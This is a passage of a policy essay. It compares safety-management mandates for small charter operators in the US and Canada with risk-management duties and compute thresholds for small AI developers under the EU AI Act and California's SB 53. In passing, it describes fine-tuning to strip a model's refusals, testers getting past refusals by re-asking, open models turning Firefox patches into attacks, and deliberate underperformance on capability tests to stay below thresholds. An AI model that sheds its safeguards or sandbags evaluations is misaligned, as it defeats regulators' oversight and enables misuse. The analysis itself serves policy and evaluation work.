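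The FAA later identified ten more accidents from 2020 and 2021, with 27 deaths, that an SMS might have prevented. One was the 2020 helicopter crash in Calabasas, California, which killed nine people. But the company already had some kind of SMS, and the NTSB had found that a lack of use and oversight of it contributed to the crash. The crash is therefore a good reason to check whether firms use their systems, but weak evidence that merely having one helps.

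### What the rejected exemption would have saved

The FAA considered an exemption for charter operators with only one pilot-in-command. It would have saved $3.0 million a year, or about $5,500 per operator. The table compares these operators with the other 1,300 Part 135 operators, using the agency's totals.

| | One pilot-in-command | All other Part 135 operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | 548 | 1,300 |
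| Yearly cost of the rule | $3.0 million | $32.3 million |
| Yearly cost per operator | about $5,500 | about $24,800 |
| Accidents in 2015–2019 that an SMS could have mitigated | 1 | 34 |
| Five years' cost per such accident | $15 million | about $4.8 million |

Opponents of the mandate can point to the last row, which shows that the rule costs about three times as much for each accident it might have mitigated among the one-pilot firms. Exempting those firms would have removed 30% of Part 135 operators from the rule, but less than 3% of the accidents it was meant to address. Inspectors would also have had 548 fewer systems to assess.

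Supporters can answer that $5,500 is not much for a business that sells flights to the public. A lone pilot who carries 4,000 passengers a year could cover it by adding about $1.40 to each fare, although a firm with fewer customers would need to add more. They can also argue that one accident is too few to justify an exemption, since there could easily have been none or three in those five years by chance. The agency's list for 2020 and 2021 includes at least one more accident in a single-pilot operation.

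The comparison also doesn't adjust for how much each group flies. A firm with one pilot makes fewer flights than a firm with 20, so it should have fewer accidents even if each flight is just as dangerous. Without flight hours, these figures can't show whether one-pilot firms are safer or just fly less.

The same proposal would have exempted air tour operators with fewer than 100 flights a year. The FAA had no data on flights, so it used the 377 operators with a single aircraft as a proxy. Exempting them would have saved $1.6 million a year, or about $4,200 per operator. The agency rejected the exemption on principle rather than on costs and benefits, so better accident figures would not necessarily have changed its decision.

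### Canada's two systems

Canada was the first country to require its aviation industry to adopt safety management systems (SMSs), according to *New Push for SMS* (Werfelman, 2017). In 2005, the regulator, Transport Canada, introduced the requirement for airlines and the companies that maintain their aircraft. In 2009 it delayed extending the requirement to the remaining sectors, partly to give them more time to prepare. Those sectors are still not covered, and over 90% of the country's commercial operators do not have to run a formal system. Canada ought to be a good place to look for an effect on safety, because for about two decades the requirement has applied to airlines but not to small operators.

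The pressure to close the gap grew after a crash in northern Ontario. Just after midnight on 31 May 2013, a helicopter hit trees soon after taking off from Moosonee, killing the two pilots and two paramedics on board. In June 2016 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigated the crash, recommended that Transport Canada require all commercial operators to have a formal SMS. *TSB Recommendation A16-12* records the board's reasons and every official reply since.

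The investigators argued that regulations provide only a baseline, because no rulebook covers every hazard of a particular operation and inspectors can't watch a company all the time. Transport Canada had inspected the helicopter's operator, Ornge RW, often and in detail, but when inspectors found faults, they relied on the company to plan and carry out its own corrections. Nobody had established whether the company, though willing, was able to do this. It had started to build an SMS, although the law did not require one. The crash was thus a failure of government oversight as well as of company management, and an SMS mandate alone would have addressed only part of the problem.

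Transport Canada agreed with the recommendation in principle. It pointed out that the operators already under the duty carried about 95% of passenger miles, and promised to review its policy over the next year and a half. Werfelman reports that in 2017 Transport Canada officials told a parliamentary committee that an SMS might be an excessive burden for small operators and that other measures might do more for their safety. The committee still recommended the wider mandate and more on-site inspections.

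The review took years longer than promised. In 2022 Transport Canada split the work into two parts, the first for manufacturers and the second for air taxis, commuter operators and other sectors still outside the duty. Formal publication of the first set of draft rules, planned for mid-2024, was then put back to spring 2025, autumn 2026 and 2027. In its latest reply, from December 2025, the regulator said it was carrying out a risk assessment for the second part and expected to start consulting the industry in spring 2026. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada rated this reply "satisfactory in part" in March 2026 and warned that the risk would persist for the foreseeable future.

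### Why the Canadian figures don't settle the question

The board makes its case partly with accident figures. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Safety management* (2025) gives these totals for 2010 to June 2025:

| Operators | Must have an SMS | Accidents | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airlines | Yes | 90 | 13 |
| Aerial work, air taxi and commuter operators | No | 766 | 221 |
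| Flight schools | No | 319 | 21 |

Air taxi, commuter and aerial work operators had more than eight times as many accidents as the airlines, and 17 times as many deaths. These are raw counts, which don't account for how many hours or flights each group flew.

Transport Canada's 95% figure allows a crude adjustment. If airlines carried 95% of passenger miles and everyone else carried 5%, the smaller commercial operators had over 300 times as many deaths per passenger mile. An SMS can't plausibly account for a ratio that large, so most of the difference must come from other things, such as smaller aircraft, shorter flights and rougher airfields. Aerial work also includes flights that carry no passengers. Comparing airlines with air taxis therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to the SMS.

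Accident trends don't settle the question either. Commercial accidents in Canada fell from 128 in 2006 to 62 in 2016, according to Werfelman. Airlines account for only about one in ten of these accidents, so most of the fall probably came from operators that weren't required to have an SMS. Some of them may have adopted one voluntarily or flown less. Still, small operators' accident numbers can evidently fall a long way without a mandate, so if American charter accidents decline after 2027, the new rule won't necessarily be the reason.

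The board's own investigations are more troubling for supporters. It made findings about safety management in 27 aviation investigations over the period, covering 30 deaths. Seventeen of the investigations, and 17 of the deaths, involved operators that did not need an SMS. The other ten investigations covered 13 deaths, which is also the total number of deaths at airlines, so it appears that every death at an operator with a mandatory SMS came in an accident where the board made findings about safety management.

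Canada has required railways to run a safety management system (SMS) since 2001. More than 20 years later, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada concludes that they have yet to show that their systems reduce risk. Over five years, the board also investigated nine occurrences on vessels whose SMS met international requirements but had failed to identify, assess or mitigate hazards. It sees these failures as a reason for better oversight and wants operators to prove that their systems work. A small firm's owner can act on a report the same day, and neither the rail nor the marine findings test how much that helps. They therefore don't settle the objection that a charter firm with three employees has little chance of making an SMS work if large railways still struggle after two decades.

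### What a convincing study would need

In its comments on the FAA's draft rule, NATA complained that nobody had run a pilot programme or a specialised analysis of SMS for smaller operators. The FAA responded that the system was scalable, but did not cite a trial. The FAA also acknowledged a lack of accident studies for SMS in general, so it had no measured effect to break down by company size.

Such a study would be hard to do with accident counts. If SMSs prevented all 35 accidents on the agency's list, the five-year total would fall from 215 to 180. Totals of this size commonly differ by about 20 between two five-year periods by chance alone, so a fall of 35 would be suggestive but not conclusive. If SMSs prevented only a third of the 35, the total would fall by 12, which researchers could not distinguish from chance. Counting only serious accidents would make an effect easier to detect.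 But one-pilot firms had only one relevant accident in five years, so no realistic effect would be detectable among them.

Researchers could learn more from events that happen often. Flight data can show how many landing approaches were too fast or too steep, and whether the number drops after a firm acts to reduce it. Even a small operator may record enough such approaches in a year to see a change. Researchers could also use the deadline to compare firms that adopt an SMS early with similar firms that wait, though they would have to allow for the possibility that early adopters were already safer.

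### Ready on paper, or ready in practice

Whether the American mandate works will depend partly on how operators meet the May 2027 deadline. *Are Operators Ready for the 2027 SMS Mandate?* (Hill, 2026) reports that just under half of the 77 respondents to the industry survey of vertical-flight operators said they already complied. More than a quarter were unprepared or only just starting. Hill is safety director of the trade association that ran the survey, and does not break the results down by operator size. Firms that answer a survey about SMS are probably more interested in the subject than those that don't, so operators as a whole may be less prepared than these results suggest.

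Other signs suggest a late rush. Southern Airways Express was one of only nine Part 135 commuter operators with a confirmed SMS, according to an April 2026 company press release quoted by Gollan in *Surf Air implements Part 135 safety management system* (2026). By September most operators had not said they would meet the mandate, according to Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026). Some may have a working system but be in no hurry to declare it. A consultant explains in NBAA's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* (2026) that oversight begins as soon as an operator submits its declaration.

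The same consultant estimates that a firm new to SMS needs six to 12 months to build one. An operator that starts in December 2026 has less than six months left. It will be tempted to copy another firm's manual and change the name, but the consultant warns that inspectors will check whether it follows the manual. The co-owner of a Houston charter company with a 16-year-old SMS, also interviewed by NBAA, says the benefits take years to appear. If so, 2028 would be too early to judge the rule by accident figures.

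In *Not Just a Date on the Calendar*, a September 2026 opinion piece published by the Flight Safety Foundation, airline pilot and quality auditor Raul Bonadia Rodrigues argues against treating the deadline as the goal. He thinks the gap between a documented system and one that people use is widest at smaller operators, because they rarely have a safety department, a data analyst or a full-time auditor, and their staff often do several jobs. Such a firm may write the documents, meet the deadline and carry on as before. Business Jet Traveler, a magazine for charter customers, comes close to the misunderstanding he fears when it describes an SMS as "a new all-encompassing guidance document".

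Rodrigues considers safety assurance, the checking of controls, the hardest component. He distinguishes a correction, which fixes the immediate problem, from corrective action, which deals with its cause. In the power-line example, rerouting the tour is a correction. Corrective action would be to ask why the company learned of the line only when a pilot came across it, and perhaps to arrange for the power company to announce new construction. A small firm can do this without a safety department, but someone has to make time for it, and a busy owner may think the new route has solved the problem.

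His article offers experience and argument, not data on small operators. It is consistent with investigators' findings at Calabasas and on Canada's railways, where organisations had management systems but did not use them well. Customers may provide some of the missing pressure. AIN (2025) reported that passengers' interest in safety was an unexpected reason for more operators to adopt SMS. But passengers who ask whether a firm has an SMS will still find it hard to learn whether anyone uses it.

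### What is known about small AI developers

There is even less evidence for AI. The EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare the ten-person CV-sorting company before and after them. California's SB 53 will provide little evidence about small developers either, because it doesn't require them to write a risk framework.

Recent research covers related questions but doesn't show whether a management system makes a small organisation safer. Casper and colleagues' count of safeguards includes some of the world's largest companies, and can't show whether a bad test result ever changed a release. The costs that companies reported in the European Commission's 2025 survey don't show whether the spending made any product safer. The framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI is too new for anyone to judge its effect on releases.

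None of this work tracks a small developer from a risk assessment to a product decision. It does not report how many small developers assess risk before release, and it documents no case in which one delayed, changed or cancelled a model because of its assessment. For now, the argument that a risk-management duty would make a small developer's product safer rests on reasoning and on the comparison with aviation, where the measured evidence is also weak.

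Researchers know more about individual controls than about management systems. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments, for instance, measured the effect of filtering training data, and that result holds whether or not the developer has a safety policy or a hazard log. The experiments didn't measure how reliably a mandate would make small companies find and apply such a control.

The effect of a management system on safety should be easier to measure in AI than in aviation, at least for some harms. Regulators could recruit 40 small makers of hiring software and choose 20 at random to receive templates and expert help with setting up a risk process. A year later, an independent tester could run the same 10,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's sex, through all 40 products. If the first group's products treated men and women noticeably more alike, the process would probably be the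 reason. The tester would not have to wait for anyone to suffer harm, and could repeat the test after the next update to see whether the improvement lasted.

A trial like this wouldn't work for catastrophic misuse, which is much rarer than air crashes. The tester could still measure whether a company had checked its model for dangerous knowledge and how well the safeguards resisted attack. These measures are substitutes for the real outcome, as steep approaches are for crashes, and a company could learn to do well on them without becoming safer in other ways. Even so, a regulator would learn more from them than from a well-written policy.

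## Whether thresholds leave capable small developers without duties

Thresholds based on staff, revenue or training compute deliberately exempt most developers from risk-management duties, so those duties don't make the exempt developers' products safer. The exemption is harmless only if these developers can't build anything very dangerous.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom (2024) warned that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing even the most basic work, regardless of where people used it or whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

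The objection grows stronger with time. A cost or compute threshold measures what goes into a model, but the harm depends on what the model can do. If a given ability takes less money and compute to reach each year, a fixed threshold covers a shrinking share of dangerous models. Developers below the threshold have the fewest staff to notice a danger, and no law requires them to look for one. A dangerous model could therefore go unnoticed until someone downloads it and uses it in an attack.

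After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. They advised against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, such as its headcount, and thought compute worked best alongside other measures. Three months later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the bill he had vetoed and no provision for small, specialised models, so his objection to that bill applies almost as well to his own law. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

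### How capability separates from size and compute

Training compute predicts capability fairly well among models of the same kind built at about the same time, but less well among models of different kinds or models built several years apart.

One reason is that engineers keep getting more capability out of each computing operation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it made by further training an earlier one, V3. Like many recent models, V3 uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token, and the usual estimate of compute counts only these "active" parameters. DeepSeek's technical report gives V3 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so training it took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek put the cost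 of the computing at about $5.6 million, plus roughly $300,000 for the further training, excluding salaries and failed experiments. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculated that R1 matched a score that a closed model had first reached only 130 days earlier.

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, may be a more recent case of a capable model below the thresholds. It performs as well as the best public model of six months earlier. Raschka lists it with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. If Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the initial training took 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold. To reach California's, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens, or much more training afterwards.

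Developers can also reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The compute that produced the stronger model doesn't count towards the new model's total. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model and used them to train s1, a version of an open model from Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and s1 did better on competition mathematics than o1-preview, a model OpenAI had released a few months before.

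People disagree about how much the leading open models owe to distillation. American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of copying from closed models, and the companies have added defences against it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, still improved its Kimi model after those defences were added. Moonshot attributes its gains to a new model design. The improvement shows that the company doesn't depend entirely on distillation, though it may still have used some.

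Fine-tuning is cheaper still. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack on a model's safeguards may cost tens of dollars, less than a hundred-thousandth of SB 1047's $10 million threshold for modified models. A spending threshold low enough to cover such an attack would also cover student projects.

Users can also add capability after the developer has finished. Models often do better when they work on a problem for longer, and training compute does not measure this. Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's score on one mathematics competition from 50% to 57% just by making it reason for longer. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed a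 single click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

The specialised models Newsom described are the hardest case for compute thresholds. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released with open weights in February 2025, reads and writes DNA instead of language. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ training operations. Later that year, scientists reported that they had used Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of nearly 300 designs they built in the laboratory, 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the developers of Evo 2 had voluntarily excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data.

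SB 53 doesn't cover a model like Evo 2, because training it took about a fiftieth of the law's compute threshold. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't cover it either, because the criteria in the Commission's guidelines include the ability to generate language, images or video. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did address such models. It set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

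Compute still has an advantage over test results, because it is harder to understate compute than to do badly on a test on purpose. But a compute threshold needs regular updating. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. By 2029 it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is well below even the EU's threshold. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then also cover more and more harmless models.

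### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Open-weight models give the best available measure of how soon others catch up with the largest closed developers. Raschka measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the most capable open model on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the most capable open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day for every day without a better open release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

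Other general measures give similar results. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 on another index at its launch in October, close to the leader's 58.

These figures may overstate open models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can, deliberately or not, prepare a model for public questions, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

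The lag also seems longer in cybersecurity, where the danger is most immediate. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October, put GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on a long simulated attack on a company network. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber at its release, but rated it well below the best closed American models.

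### Rich companies with little revenue

The organisations behind these models are small by some measures and very large by others. DeepSeek's report on V3 names about 200 contributors, which is below the EU's staff ceiling for an SME. Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, reports that Moonshot, founded in 2023, told investors its annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million in June 2026. By that figure, which projects current subscriptions and usage over a full year, Moonshot was well below California's $500 million threshold.

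Yet *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that investors were valuing Moonshot at $50 billion by September, and puts DeepSeek at around $74 billion and Z.AI at $66 billion. Companies valued this highly can easily afford a risk-management process, whatever their revenue.

It is unclear whether Moonshot's models count as frontier models in California. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that Kimi K3, the version released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a twentieth of them were active, Moonshot would have reached the EU's threshold after training on about 12 trillion tokens, but California's only after about 120 trillion. The model could then have systemic risk under EU law but fall outside SB 53 altogether.

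The capable "small" developers of 2026 are mostly well-funded companies, not five-person start-ups. Legislators could apply duties to them without burdening ordinary small businesses by setting thresholds based on what a developer spends on AI, as the Carnegie paper proposed. Such thresholds would not cover people who modify a finished model, because they need hardly any money to do it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

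### What attackers do with cheap open models

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through the steps of an attack. Security firms originally used these frameworks to test their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attacks have become cheaper largely because people can combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

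In tests, the safeguards in open models did little to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

This is evidence that open models make misuse cheaper and faster, but the misuse falls short of the catastrophe that frontier laws address. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The mention of resold access means that attackers also get some of their models from closed developers, who can monitor users and already have the fullest duties. Extending those duties to every open developer would not affect this supply.

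Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes the sceptics' case. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model, was so good at hacking that some commentators predicted disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3, whose weights are open to everyone, has since reached the same level. In early autumn he argued that little had changed, but he is less sure after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October. He still expects a costly and turbulent period of repairs rather than a collapse, and points out that a flaw like the one in Firefox isn't enough for an attack, because the attacker must also get people to visit a hostile website. He admits he is not a security expert, and a few months without a disaster is limited evidence.

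### Whether the lag gives enough warning

Defenders of high thresholds can reply that the best closed models lead on all the measures above, so rules for the largest developers still give everyone else months of warning. On this view, small developers need no duties of their own, because others have already found out what equally capable models can do.

The answer is reasonable for computer security. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a window for preparation, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair weaknesses. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, urged organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. If open models are six to seven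 months behind, anyone may be able to download a model with that ability by June or July 2027. With a lag of four months, the date would be April.

With six months' warning, a careful company can install updates and close unused connections, but legislators can't do much. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, which took effect three months later. The warning helps regulators only if they already have the power to impose duties on a developer below the threshold.

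The reply is weaker for biology. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but new vaccines or controls on laboratory suppliers would probably take longer than the lag. Specialised models may arrive without any warning. The developers of Evo 2 were at the frontier of their field, so no larger company had tested a similar model before them.

### Four developers under EU and Californian rules

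Four invented developers show where the gaps are.

The hiring-tool start-up has 12 employees and builds on another company's model. The efficient laboratory has 40 employees and sells access to a closed general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens (6 × 10²⁴ operations). The open-weight laboratory has 200 employees and $200 million in annual revenue, and publishes a model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10²⁶ operations). A volunteer group downloads that open model, trains it on another 300 million tokens so that it stops refusing requests, and releases it online for free.

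| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring-tool start-up | From December 2027, a risk-management process, a quality management system (QMS) and technical documentation, with relief for its size | Nothing |
| Efficient laboratory | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but no risk-management duty unless the Commission designates the model | Nothing |
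| Open-weight laboratory | All duties for models with systemic risk, including testing, risk assessment and incident reports | A report with each new frontier model, incident reports and no retaliation against whistleblowers, but no risk framework |
| Volunteer group | Normally nothing | Probably nothing |

The start-up has the most detailed management duties in the EU, although its product could not cause a catastrophe. EU legislators intended this because they wanted to protect job applicants.

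The efficient laboratory is the kind of developer Newsom had in mind. Its model could be as capable as the best models from a year or two earlier, yet neither law requires it to assess what the model could help someone do. It would have even fewer duties in the EU if it published the model under a qualifying open licence.

The open-weight laboratory stays in California's lighter tier because of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act would impose most of the full duties on it if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

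The volunteers have used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and would need more than 50,000 times as many to reach the Commission's indicative threshold for becoming a provider. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning and adds the compute of later modifications to the original training compute. A very literal reader might therefore count the volunteers as frontier developers, but legislators are very unlikely to have meant that. The most dangerous version of the model therefore comes from the group with no duties. Giving the group duties would not help much, because people who set out to remove safeguards are unlikely to keep a hazard log. Requiring the open-weight laboratory to run tampering tests before release would help more.

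### Capability triggers and Annex XIII

Legislators could instead use capability triggers, which depend on a model's test results. The simplest might require a risk-management process from any developer whose model can carry out a whole attack on a company network, regardless of how many employees the developer has.

The EU has the beginnings of such a rule. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if its training stayed below 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act sets out what it must consider:

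- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how independently it works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
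- the number of registered end users.

The efficient laboratory could come under the full duties this way, and could ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's results.

The power has two weaknesses. It covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission would struggle to use it on a DNA model, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. Under the Act, it also depends on whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and an open model that is six months behind arguably doesn't match them. But a model that could break into hospital computers in April can still do so in October, after better models have appeared. An absolute test of what a model can do would be a better guide to danger.

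In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed combining the two kinds of measure. Regulators would use compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and the required safeguards would depend on the results. Some large developers already use capability triggers voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model could do this. If a laboratory with specialist staff can't get a clear answer, a 40-person company will often be unsure whether it has reached the trigger.

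### Who pays for the test

When a duty depends on a model's capabilities, a developer has to pay for tests before it knows whether the duty applies, whereas checking a staff or revenue threshold costs nothing. If every small developer had to commission an expert evaluation first, the capability trigger would impose much of the burden it was supposed to spare them.

A test can be cheap to run, though. AISI estimates that one run of its 32-step network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Ten runs, the number AISI used, would cost about $460 at the higher price. GLM-5.2 averaged about $6 per task on the short tasks it could always solve, so one pass through all 70 short tasks would cost about $430, or somewhat more because the harder ones take longer. A developer could therefore run both tests and get a rough first answer on a model's hacking ability for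 less than $1,000.

The main expense in testing is writing the tests. Experts built AISI's simulated networks, and the institute estimates that a human specialist would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. Governments can pay for the tests once and let every developer use them. But they would have to keep some tests private and run those themselves, because developers could train for published tests and a good test of dangerous biological knowledge could help a criminal.

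Testing in two stages would keep the cost down. If 200 small laboratories each finished a model in the same year and a full expert evaluation cost €100,000, evaluating every model would cost €20 million. If a €1,000 screening test selected ten models for full evaluation, the total would be €1.2 million, and the other 190 laboratories would pay only €1,000 each. The screening would miss some dangerous models, especially if it covered hacking but not biology.

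Developers might also do badly on tests on purpose to stay below the threshold. AISI's testers repeated a task when DeepSeek's model refused it, but a developer could record the refusal and stop. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because it didn't try to get the best out of them. Regulators would therefore need fixed instructions on how hard testers should try, and would have to repeat some of the tests.

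Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's help once the weights are released, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. But by then anyone else can download the weights too, so a trigger for open models works only if someone runs the test before release.

### Seats and operating conditions

Aviation regulators rarely base the strictness of technical rules on how many employees an operator has. In the US, a scheduled service with ten or more passenger seats must meet the airline rules, while one with a small propeller aeroplane of nine seats or fewer can usually operate under the lighter commuter rules. A charter aircraft with ten or more passenger seats needs a second pilot. So does a smaller one that carries passengers in cloud, unless the operator has approval to use an autopilot instead. These requirements depend on how many people a flight puts at risk and how difficult the flight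 is, so they are the same for a firm with three employees as for one with 300.

The number of business users in Annex XIII of the AI Act roughly corresponds to aviation's seat count, and the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, roughly corresponds to a list of difficult operating conditions. Both work better for finished products than for open models, whose developers can't see how people use them.

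Aviation regulators also have an easier job because the manufacturer has already tested the aircraft. It must show how much the aircraft can carry and how it behaves when an engine fails before any charter firm can buy it for passenger flights, so a lone pilot doesn't have to work this out. The hiring-tool start-up could rely on the developer of its underlying model in the same way, but the efficient laboratory could not, because it develops the model itself. At the prices DeepSeek reported, the laboratory's training run would have cost about $10 million, and it could reasonably spend another $1,000 to find out whether its model can break into a company's network.
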